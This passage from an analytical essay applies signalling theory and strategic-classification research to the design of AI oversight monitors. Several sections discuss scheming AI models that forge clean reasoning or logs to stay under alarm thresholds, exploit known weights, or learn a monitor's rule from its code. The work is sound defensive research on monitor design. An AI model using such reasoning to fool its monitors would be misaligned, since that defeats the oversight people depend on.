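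In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues find the same limit in cryptography. Some security systems have to check that a large number is prime, and an adversary may supply one that isn't. A standard test wrongly accepts such a number at most a quarter of the time, so k independent repetitions should bring the risk down to 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. If that happens with probability p, the risk is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p, which never falls below p because the error affects every repetition. For a computer without error correction that has run for a month, Gunn and colleagues estimate p at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that designers usually aim for.

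Unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates. Gunn and colleagues consider police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time, rates they base on experiments with staged crimes. They add a small chance that the line-up is biased, for example because staff steer witnesses towards the suspect. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and 1 percent of line-ups are biased, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94 percent after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59 percent after ten. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would hardly ever all pick the same person, even if he were guilty, so their agreement is mostly evidence of bias. The 1 percent is an assumption, but even if only 1 line-up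 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

A forger can raise suspicion by looking too clean. Suppose innocent agents have a clean reading in 90 percent of rounds, independently from round to round, while a successful forger has one every time. If a guilty agent's chance of forging successfully is ε = 0.2, twenty clean rounds in a row are about 0.9²⁰/0.2, or 0.6, times as likely from an innocent agent as from a guilty one. A spotless record would then be weak evidence of guilt. But this only catches careless forgers, because one who included as many small blemishes as an innocent agent would get the full factor of 1/ε, or 5, in favor of innocence.

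### Why the extra cost to the guilty matters

The size of ε depends partly on how many guilty parties find forging worth the effort. In a simple model, suppose the benefit of avoiding the alarm varies evenly from 0 to 10 among guilty parties, and any of them can forge the signal with an effort of 8 on the same scale. A fifth of them will do so, which limits the likelihood ratio to 5. If forging took an effort of 9.5, only a twentieth would do so, and the limit would be 20.

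Expense alone does not make a signal useful to a monitor. Suppose that innocent parties also had to pay 8 to show the signal, and that their payoffs covered the same range. Only a fifth of them would pay, the same share as in the other group, so the signal would not help the monitor tell the two groups apart.

Economists have studied this since Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examined how employers could learn anything from an applicant's education. In his example, each worker is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't tell which. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

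Less productive workers will skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* > 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even if education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost both groups y, no requirement would separate them, because everyone would meet a requirement below 1 and nobody would meet one above it. Spence says the critical assumption of his model is that the signal costs less for the people it is supposed to identify.

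Spence's employers eventually find out how productive each worker is and adjust what they offer the next applicants. But a monitor's developers may never learn that a forger got through. They would then record the case as innocent, which would make the forged signal look more trustworthy.

Biologists have long argued about the same question. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden, an idea known as the handicap principle. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) quotes a later summary of his view: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Many biologists accepted the principle after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a mathematical model that Grafen said vindicated it.

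In Grafen's model, a male of true quality q chooses how much to advertise, a, and females infer a quality p from what they see. His fitness is w(a, p, q). It falls with more advertising and rises when females think better of him. The model also requires the ratio

(change in w per unit of a) / (change in w per unit of p)

to increase with q. Because the top is negative, this means that better males lose less from extra advertising, relative to what they gain from a better reputation. Under these conditions there is a stable outcome in which females judge every male correctly. Grafen himself points out that the signal would fail if it were equally costly to good and bad males.

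Penn and Számadó argue that this model doesn't support Zahavi's principle. The males in it don't waste anything. They advertise until doing more would cost them more than it gains, and worse males reach that point sooner. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) generalise the argument in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They show that honesty depends on how a signaller's fitness changes when it moves away from the honest signal. The honest signal itself can have any cost, including zero or a negative cost, which means that sending it is a benefit. In a model where costs and benefits simply add up, for example, adding the same cost to every signal doesn't change the gain from switching to a dishonest one.

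The two sides disagree about what to call Grafen's model, but both accept that it works because the signal burdens worse males more. Similarly, a good exculpatory signal for a monitor could place no burden on an innocent agent, as long as a guilty one has to give up something to copy it. A requirement that burdens every agent, such as a long written justification for each action, adds nothing unless guilty agents find it harder to meet.

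Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) note in *A general signalling theory* that a signal can also be honest because high-quality signallers gain more from sending it, even without a difference in cost. In monitoring, however, a scheming model may gain more from looking innocent than an innocent agent does. An alarm may take away the scheming model's one chance to carry out a plan, while the innocent agent may only lose some time. To separate the two, the signal's extra cost to the scheming model has to be greater than the extra benefit that model gets from looking innocent.

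*Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) shows that a stable signalling system need only be honest "on average" if signallers use several different strategies, and concludes that perfect honesty will almost never occur. So a monitor's designers shouldn't assume that ε is zero just because most clean signals have turned out to be honest.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies what happens when lying is possible but penalized. A sender knows a fact about itself, represented by a number t between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver to believe that t is higher than it is. In a simple version of the model, claiming x carries a penalty of k(x − t)². The penalty is zero for the truth, and each further step of exaggeration adds more to it than the last. It could come from the work of falsifying records, from an audit that punishes lies, or from a dislike of lying.

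If k is close to zero, most senders make the highest claims available and the receiver learns little. If k is very large, almost all senders tell nearly the truth. In between, almost all exaggerate. The receiver expects this and discounts their claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. The receiver can still work out t for senders with low values, because each exaggerates by a predictable amount. But senders near the top run out of higher claims, so they all make the highest one, however large k is. Kartik contrasts this with models that have no highest claim, in which every sender can be distinguished.

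A monitor's scale usually has a best possible reading, so in a system like Kartik's the cleanest readings would be the hardest to tell apart. Under the model, audits also seem to be a better deterrent than general paperwork, because an accurate audit with a penalty for false statements would not penalize an honest party.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested these ideas in a laboratory experiment in which senders could use free messages, spend money to make themselves more credible, or do both. Senders preferred free messages. As their interests moved further from the receiver's, those messages became less reliable, and senders with high values began to burn money to back them up. Kartik's model of lying costs fitted their behaviour best. The participants were people, however, and many people dislike lying even when it is free. A monitor's designers can't assume that a scheming model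 shares that reluctance.

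## Scoring rules for people who respond to the score

Guilty parties have less reason to forge a signal when the monitor gives less credit for it, so the choice of scoring rule affects how truthful the data will be. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money to change their features and get a better decision. Most of this work concerns people, such as loan applicants, students and online sellers. The features in this work correspond to the channel readings in a monitor.

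### Planning for the response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury moves first and publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. The Contestant sees it and may then change features x into features y at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which its verdict on the new features matches the correct verdict on the original ones.

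Their opening example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books. They argue that keeping the rule secret would not help for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions.

The Jury's task is easy if every set of features has a price g and the Contestant pays only for the increase:

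c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}

Suppose a school wants to admit families whose features are worth more than 10. If it publishes 10 as the cutoff, every family above 8 can get in. But if it publishes 12, only families above 10 can reach the cutoff for less than 2, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the same approach works with many features. If the effort needed to change the features is a weighted sum of the changes, the best classifier uses the same weights, and the Jury only has to find the right cutoff. How well each feature predicts the truth affects the cutoff but not the weights. These weights also minimise how far a given amount of effort can move a weighted sum.

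However, this result relies on the Contestant being able to trade one feature for another without effort, like a family that sells books to pay for piano lessons. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under this assumption, moving between any two sets of features must take no effort in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. It seems especially unrealistic for a monitor, because letting its action log look worse doesn't make it any easier for a model to forge clean reasoning.

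More general cost functions are harder to handle. If the Contestant has k ways of changing features, each with its own cost function, and always uses the one with the lowest cost, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k. For arbitrary cost functions, finding a classifier close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This is true even if the costs behave like distances and the Jury knows the right answer for every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) responds to this difficulty by studying classifiers that are only locally optimal. The hardness result applies to worst-case populations, and the accuracy it requires gets stricter as the number of possible cases grows, so a developer may still be able to find a good rule for one particular monitor.

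Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated the gaming. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its assumptions about how hard it is to change each feature were only roughly right. Hybrids of the two classifiers were often both accurate and resistant to gaming.

A more basic problem with raising the cutoff on a monitor is that honest models don't forge. If a developer demanded cleaner readings in anticipation of forgery, honest models between the old and new cutoffs would set off false alarms. Raising the cutoff works for the school because deserving families between 10 and 12 also respond by buying books.

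### Using data less than they seem to deserve

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Each person has a natural action η, which is what the data would show without any gaming, and a gaming ability γ. The scorer sees x and gives the person a result of βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the data. People want a higher result and respond by showing

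x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The scorer wants the result to be as close to η as possible. The constant β₀ can correct for the average amount of gaming, but not for differences between people.

If m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from underusing real differences between people. The second is the error from differences in gaming. It grows with the fourth power of the weight because a higher weight both makes people game more and gives their gaming more influence on the result.

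A scorer who expected no gaming would set the weight β to 1, and the error would be 1, no better than ignoring the data. After noticing the gaming, the scorer might collect new data and re-estimate the weight by regression, which gives 1/(1 + β²), where β is the previous weight. Repeating this eventually leads to a weight of 0.68, where the rule best fits the data it produces, but the error is lowest at a weight of 0.59.

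| What the scorer does | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Breaks the commitment, before people react | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Breaks the commitment, after people react | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 hardly affects the fit, because the fit is at its best there, but it reduces gaming and so makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than any positive weight at which refitting would settle.

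The last two rows show why this commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, people game less, so the data look more reliable and a regression gives a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 reduces the error until people react, and then the error becomes worse than before. If the scorer keeps refitting, the weight goes to 0.65, then 0.71, and eventually back to 0.68. Competition adds to the pressure, because a bank that deliberately uses credit data less than its rivals do will make worse loans than they do, unless its own rule is important enough to change how borrowers behave.

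A developer who regularly retrains a monitor on recent cases is refitting in this sense. Retraining helps, as it did with Lowd and Meek's spam filters, and in the example it removes most of the error from gaming. To get the rest of the benefit, the developer would have to keep a weight that looks too low, even when a higher one would have done better on last month's cases.

Frankel and Kartik also consider cases in which worse people game more, such as online selling, where a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. This is closer to a monitor's situation, and commitment can help much more. Suppose the correlation between η and γ is close to −1, and gaming ability, multiplied by m, varies slightly more than a quarter as much as η. At a weight of 2, gaming halves the visible differences between people and the weight doubles them again, so the result is almost perfect.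 Refitting instead leads to a weight near 4, at which bad sellers game so much more than good ones that everyone looks nearly the same.

The best weight in this example is twice what a scorer would choose if there were no gaming. So "underusing" data means giving them less weight than a regression on the resulting data would, which can still be more than a naive scorer would give them. This approach works only because gaming shrinks the differences predictably instead of erasing them.

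The advice can also reverse if the scorer wants to learn about gaming ability. With m = 1 and no correlation, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that the scorer should set the weight above the refitted one if gaming ability makes up more than 38 percent of what it wants to measure. A developer trying to find out which models forge might therefore want a test that rewards forging heavily, even though such a test would make a bad main monitor.

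### Combining several features

Ball (2024), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to scores that combine several features, such as credit scores. A sender has an intrinsic level η_j on each feature j and can distort it by d_j, so the feature shows

x_j = η_j + d_j

A receiver makes a decision y, which should match the sender's true quality. The sender simply wants y to be high and has a utility of

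y − ½ Σ d_j²/δ_j

where δ_j is the sender's ability to distort feature j. The higher the ability, the cheaper each distortion.

Suppose the decision is a weighted sum of the features, with weights b_j. One more unit of distortion on feature j raises the decision by b_j and adds d_j/δ_j to the sender's costs. The sender keeps going until the two are equal, so

d_j = b_j δ_j

Distortion equals weight times ability.

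If all senders have the same ability, their distortion of the feature does the receiver no harm. With a weight of 0.2 and an ability of 15, every sender adds 3 to the feature, and the receiver subtracts 3. The senders have wasted their effort, but the receiver learns as much as it would have without the distortion. If abilities differ, the receiver can't tell how much to subtract for each sender. A reading of 10 could come from a sender with an intrinsic level of 8 and an ability of 10, or from one with a level of 6 and an ability of 20. The receiver can still subtract the average distortion, but each sender's deviation from that average remains as noise.

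Here is an example with two features. Quality has a variance of 1, and each feature measures it with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. Nobody can distort the first feature. On the second, ability averages 15 with a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated to quality. A weight of b₂ therefore adds noise with a variance of 25b₂² to the second feature. If everyone had an ability of exactly 15, the best weights would be 0.333 on each feature, and the average squared error would be 0.333. With unequal abilities, the possibilities are:

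| Rule | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for equal abilities | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.642 |
| First feature only | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Receiver sees the features and refits | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Receiver sees only a score | 0.432 | 0.173 | 0.395 |
| Receiver commits to a decision rule | 0.415 | 0.170 | 0.394 |

The first rule does worse than ignoring the second feature. In the third row, the receiver cannot commit to a rule, and the weights are the ones that repeated refitting converges to. Distortion doubles the noise in the second feature from 1 to 2, so that feature gets half the weight of the first.

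The fourth row is Ball's main case. An intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, sees the features and commits to a formula, but gives the receiver only the resulting score. This partly solves the commitment problem, because the receiver can't adjust the weights of features it doesn't see. But the receiver will follow the score only if it is right on average, so the intermediary has to make up for a low weight on the second feature with a high weight on the first. If the receiver could see the features afterwards, it would prefer weights of 0.389 and 0.222.

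Ball proves that with independent errors, the best score underweights at least one feature and overweights at least one other, unless it is the same as the refitted rule. Underweighting is strongest for features on which ability varies a lot and for features that measure quality accurately. An accurate feature still gets more weight than a less accurate one that is equally easy to manipulate. But people distort a feature more when its weight is higher, so the intermediary gains more by reducing the weight on an accurate feature.

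A receiver that can commit to its own decisions does even better. It does not need to overweight anything to keep the score believable, so every weight is lower than in the best score. Senders also put less effort into distortion on average.

In the example, though, commitment matters much less than accounting for unequal abilities. Refitting reduces the error from 0.642 to 0.400, and full commitment reduces it only slightly further, to 0.394. Ball also cites some evidence that planning for manipulation works in practice: in a field experiment in Kenya, a rule designed this way beat one trained without considering manipulation.

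Adding randomness doesn't help in Ball's model. A sender who cares only about the average decision responds to the average weights, so random variation adds error without discouraging distortion. Ball notes that it might discourage senders who dislike risk. The case for randomness is also stronger with yes-or-no decisions. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies a Jury that publishes a probability of acceptance for each set of features. A sharp cutoff gives people just below it a large reward for a small change. If the probability rises gradually instead, the same change may gain them too little to be worth making. But some decisions near the old cutoff will then be wrong by chance.

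### Applying this to AI monitors

Part of Ball's argument applies here. Scheming models may forge their signals while honest models don't, which is an extreme case of unequal ability. A monitor can't subtract the average amount of forging from every reading, because that would penalise honest models and barely affect scheming ones.

The formulas for the weights are less useful. Ball assumes that ability to distort is unrelated to quality, but in a monitor the two are closely related. Frankel and Kartik allow the two to be related, but only in a model with one feature.

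Both models also minimise average squared error, which is a poor goal when the bad cases are rare. Suppose one AI model in a thousand has a forging ability of 10 on the second feature and the rest have none. The variance of ability is then only about 0.1. Using this variance instead of 25 in the two-feature example reduces the best committed weight on the second feature from 0.333 to 0.329. The change is tiny because forging is so rare. But with that weight, a scheming model would move the feature by 3.3, more than twice its normal standard deviation. A monitor's designer therefore has to work out separately what scheming models will do.

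Another difference is that effort rises smoothly with distortion in Ball's model. The first small distortion takes almost no effort, so every sender distorts a little, and halving a weight halves the distortion. A scheming model facing an alarm threshold only needs to get below it. Suppose it has to remove 2 points from the total by forging one channel. It must lower the reading by 2 if the channel's weight is 1, and by 4 if the weight is 0.5. If it can lower the reading by at most 3, the attack fails at the lower weight. If its limit is 5 and the extra effort is still worthwhile, it just forges more. So the small amount of underweighting these models support may achieve very little against a determined forger.

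Finally, the scored parties in these models know the rule. Lowering a weight can discourage forging only if potential forgers learn of the change or guess it. A scheming model that overestimates how much clean reasoning counts may forge it anyway, although the lower weight still limits what the model gains.

### When the scorer doesn't know the costs

Hardt and colleagues, Frankel and Kartik, and Ball all assume that the scorer knows how hard it is for people to game the score, at least on average. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) studies a scorer who doesn't know this and has to commit to one classifier without a trial run. Its examples include financial regulation and vaccination policy, where even one bad round could do serious harm. A single miss could also do serious harm when a monitor has to catch a scheming model's first attempt.

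They show that a good guess at the costs may not be enough. For any two different sets of costs of the kind they study, there is a population in which a classifier that makes no errors under one set does no better than chance under the other.

That population is a worst case, but errors can also be common in a more ordinary one. Suppose there are equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, and their scores are normally distributed around 2 and −2 respectively, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the scorer knows exactly how far applicants can raise their scores, it can shift the cutoff by that amount and misclassify only 2.3 percent of applicants. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's formula implies that misjudging the distance by 1 raises the error rate to 8 percent, and misjudging it by 2 raises it to 25 percent. For example, if the scorer expects applicants to gain 4 points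 but they can gain only 2, it sets the cutoff too high and rejects half of the qualified applicants.

Misjudging the effort needed to change a feature does the most damage when the feature is easy to change. If one unit of change is estimated to take 0.1 units of effort, someone with 1 unit of effort to spend can move the feature by 10 units, but if it actually takes 0.05, they can move it by 20. The same proportional mistake about a feature estimated to take 10 units of effort per unit of change raises the distance only from 0.1 to 0.2. A monitor's developer should therefore work hardest on estimating the effort needed to forge the channels that seem easiest to forge.

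Deliberately assuming that gaming is easy isn't safe, because the scorer then raises the cutoff and fails qualified applicants who could have reached a lower one. In a monitor, the equivalent mistake would cause false alarms about honest models.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead have the scorer specify a range of plausible costs and choose the classifier with the smallest error under the worst costs in that range. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the costs that most increase the current classifier's error and adjusts the classifier to them. It also penalises weight on features that are easy to change. The range should be just wide enough to include the true costs, because protecting against implausible costs makes the classifier less accurate under plausible ones.

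*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know how much effort gaming takes but not how much it will help them. They can also make a genuine improvement, which takes more effort but usually raises their score further. A firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold, partly because gaming, the easier option, is then less likely to be enough. For a scheming model, the equivalent of genuine improvement would be to abandon its plan. A stricter threshold could encourage this only if the model would rather abandon the plan than risk an alarm.

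The cost of gaming a score can also depend on the scorer's earlier decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The paper models a firm that chooses a classifier knowing that its choice will affect the cost of gaming later, but not exactly how. In simulations based partly on admissions data, the best strategy gave up some accuracy in the first round to reduce losses in the second. Part of the benefit came from steering future costs to make gaming harder.

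Something similar could happen to a monitor. If developers rely heavily on one channel and then train new models on transcripts the monitor has passed, they may select for whatever made that channel look clean, which could make the channel easier to forge. This would be a reason to limit a channel's weight even while it still works well.

A scorer can also choose how much of the rule to reveal. In Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the scorer publishes a set of possible classifiers and privately picks one of them. The people in this model are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every classifier in the set. For instance, an employer might announce that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so applicants have to prepare for both.

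Suppose a forger needs to remove 2 points from a monitor's score, and the developer gives a weight of 2 to either channel A or channel B and ignores the other. Forging one unit takes an effort of 1 on A and 2 on B. A forger who knew which channel counted would need an effort of 1 if it was A or 2 if it was B. A forger who didn't know would have to forge both to be certain of success, for a total effort of 3. But that forger could also gamble by forging only A, with an effort of 1, so the protection depends on how much the forger fears being caught.

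Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the best amount of ambiguity is generally between full disclosure and complete secrecy. Ambiguity stops some unqualified people from getting accepted by gaming the score, but it also discourages qualified people who would have changed their features to correct a wrong rejection. This harm to qualified people is a much weaker argument for disclosure when applied to honest models, because they don't need to fake anything to pass a well-designed monitor.

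## Measuring what it costs to fake a signal

The best weights for a score depend on how hard each feature is to fake, and a bad guess about this difficulty can ruin the score. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the difficulty in the Kenyan field experiment that Ball mentions. They paid people to change how they used their phones and recorded how much each behaviour changed. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the costs of all 64 behaviours in an online appendix on the American Economic Association's website.

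### Paying for one behaviour at a time

Some Kenyan lenders base decisions about small loans on how applicants use their phones, which gives applicants a reason to change that use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that imitated such a lender but paid people instead of lending to them. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and 1,557 people in Nairobi took part.

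Each week, the app made each participant a randomly chosen offer. In control weeks the payment didn't depend on phone use, so the records showed what people did naturally. In other weeks it depended on a single behaviour. One offer paid 12 shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers deducted money for each action. Because the rates were also assigned at random, the researchers could attribute average differences in behaviour to the payments.

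To turn these responses into costs, they assumed, like Ball, that each further change to a behaviour is harder than the last. If someone naturally sends x₀ texts a week, sending x instead takes an effort of ½c(x − x₀)², where c is the cost parameter. When each text earns β, the person sends

x = x₀ + β/c

This is Ball's result that distortion equals weight times ability, with 1/c as the ability. Dividing the payment by the average change in behaviour therefore gives an estimate of c. With several behaviours, the formula becomes x = x₀ + C⁻¹β, where β is now a list of payments and C is a table of costs. The last two columns here follow from the formulas:

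| Behaviour | Cost (cents per squared action) | Cost of ten more a week | Extra actions if each pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 1.8 cents | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | $3.02 | 0.2 |

Behaviours that need someone else's help were often harder to change, although receiving texts (0.037) was nearly as easy as sending them.

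The table C can also record that changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. For instance, paying people for missed incoming calls also made them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call. Most of these effects were too small to measure reliably, so the researchers set them all to zero.

Even the main cost estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. The assumption about rising costs held up fairly well, since behaviour moved roughly in proportion to the payment, though less when the offer was a deduction. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people, and a scorer can't subtract that variation.

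The estimates get very large for complex behaviours. The cost for average call duration is about 3.1 million, which would mean that lengthening the average call by one second takes more than $15,000 worth of effort. That figure shouldn't be read literally, because participants didn't respond measurably and the estimation method deliberately pulls costs upwards when the data are thin. This is a reasonable way to keep noise out of a credit score, but it would be dangerous in a monitor, because it would make a channel that nobody had tested properly look very hard to forge.

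### What the costs do to the weights

Ordinary regression looks for the weights that best predict an outcome y from natural behaviour x₀. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the intercept α and weights β that minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x₀ + C⁻¹β))²

The weights appear twice because they determine both how the score is calculated from the data and how people change the data. Each person's gaming ability is unknown, so the method averages over many random draws from the estimated distribution of abilities.

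The researchers then tested whole scoring rules. In one offer, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. So that the rules would fit on a small screen, each used at most three behaviours. The two rules for income were:

| Behaviour | Cost | Weight in standard rule (cents) | Weight in cost-aware rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
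| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The cost-aware rule shrank the weight on texts sent by 73 percent and the weight on calls made by only 13 percent. Under the standard rule, the formula predicts that a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week and gain 4.5 cents. Under the cost-aware rule, the same person would send 3 fewer and gain only 0.3 cents, because the gain is proportional to the square of the weight.

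A developer could skip most of this work by leaving out the behaviours that are easy to fake. The appendix reports a simulation of that option using the measured costs. For income, a standard rule restricted to the harder half of the behaviours achieved 96 percent of the cost-aware rule's reduction in extra error. For scores on an intelligence test, the restricted rule did slightly worse than the unrestricted standard rule, because the easy behaviours carried information that the harder ones lacked. Leaving out easy channels can therefore be a good shortcut when the remaining ones are informative enough.

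Retraining was less dependable. In an artificial example with three features, Björkegren and colleagues refitted the weights after each round of gaming, using only the latest data. The rule swung between relying heavily on the easiest feature to game and nearly ignoring it, and its squared error stayed above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the cost-aware rule. Refitting on the data from all previous rounds stopped the swings and reduced the error to 7.2. They chose the example to show how bad gaming can get, but it still gives developers who retrain a monitor a reason to keep the old cases.

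### What disclosing the rule cost

The researchers randomly varied how much participants knew. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the weights, along with a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics, over all the outcomes tested:

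| What participants knew | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The outcome and the weights | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3 percent rise for the cost-aware rule, but they measure it relative to the secret standard rule, as if a developer changed the weights and published them at the same time. Relative to its own secret version, the cost-aware rule's error rose by about 11 percent. When both rules were disclosed, the cost-aware rule had 11 percent less error than the standard rule, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.02). The result for income alone was in the same direction but far from conclusive.

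The standard rule did better when secret than the cost-aware rule did when public. Participants who had to guess the weights moved a behaviour in the direction the rule rewarded only 39 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those who saw them. Guessing also failed in Lowd and Meek's spam test, where adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam.

However, these conditions favored secrecy. Each offer lasted a week, participants learned their payment only at the end, and nobody who had seen the weights for an outcome was later given the secret version. A real attacker may be more patient. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who studied a lender's decisions for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy is also hard to rely on when the monitored model may have read descriptions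 of the monitor or found its code.

The cost-aware rule is best seen as a way to limit the damage from a leak. Disclosure added 86 cents to the standard rule's error and 42 cents to the cost-aware rule's. This protection sacrificed little accuracy. On data without any gaming, the cost-aware rule would have had 8 cents more error than the standard rule, but in the weeks when the rules were actually secret, it did no worse. A developer can therefore use cost-aware weights and also keep them secret.

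The percentages may not be the same elsewhere. The researchers preferred outcomes where the two rules differed substantially, which probably made gaming look more harmful than it would be for a typical outcome. Phone use also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and test scores, so the error could fall only slightly but could rise a lot. When the analysis was limited to people the app had never paid for any of the behaviours in the rule, the cost-aware rule still did better when disclosed, but the standard rule's error was lower when disclosed ($4.68) than in secret ($5.12). The secret figure is very imprecise, but the advantage of cost-aware weights seems better established than the exact value of secrecy.

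The model also mispredicted how much people would game the rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, although its prediction for the cost-aware rule was close. It was much better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that cost estimates may not need to be precise, as long as they steer the rule away from weights that encourage heavy gaming.

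### Asking people to guess the costs

An experiment with 1,557 people is expensive, so the researchers also tried a survey in which 13 experts and 158 online workers predicted how Kenyan phone owners would respond to payments. In one question, the researchers described a typical person who sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if each text earned 2 cents. The online workers got a bonus for each prediction within 25 percent of the experimental result.

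The survey estimates correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30) and understated how much the costs differ between behaviours. Among seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100, while the survey estimates ranged only from 3.8 to 5.9, a factor of 1.5. The averaging method may explain some of this gap. The researchers calculated a cost from each answer and then averaged the costs, and an answer that predicted no change produced an enormous cost. A few such answers can dominate the average for every behaviour and make the averages look alike.

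Even so, in simulations of the disclosed income rule, the survey's poor cost estimates produced about 80 percent of the improvement that measured costs did. They didn't help for intelligence. If a developer can't run an experiment, expert guesses may be better than assuming that nobody will fake anything, but they are weak evidence that one channel is a hundred times harder to forge than another.

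Some respondents also noticed that they could profit from long calls. One pointed out that if a call cost 4 cents a minute and earned 2 cents a second, two friends could leave the line open all day. Yet average call duration was one of the behaviours that barely responded to the incentives in the experiment. Participants may not have thought of this method, or the way the app calculated and capped payments may have made it unattractive. A measured cost reflects only the methods people tried, so someone who later finds a better one may pay far less. Asking people how they would cheat could therefore usefully supplement measurements of how much they do.

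### When faking gets cheaper

Technology can also make a signal easier to fake for everyone at once. Job applications are a recent example. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace where freelancers apply for jobs. They measured how closely applications were tailored to the job posting and used this measure to examine what happened when language models made writing easy. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value any information beyond the applicant's price.

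A tailored letter could provide that information because it took effort and skill. In Spence's terms, it separated applicants only as long as weaker applicants found it harder to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the introduction of an AI cover letter tool on the same site. Applicants with access to the tool sent better tailored letters and heard back from employers more often. Weaker writers' letters improved the most, so the tool reduced the difference that had made letters informative.

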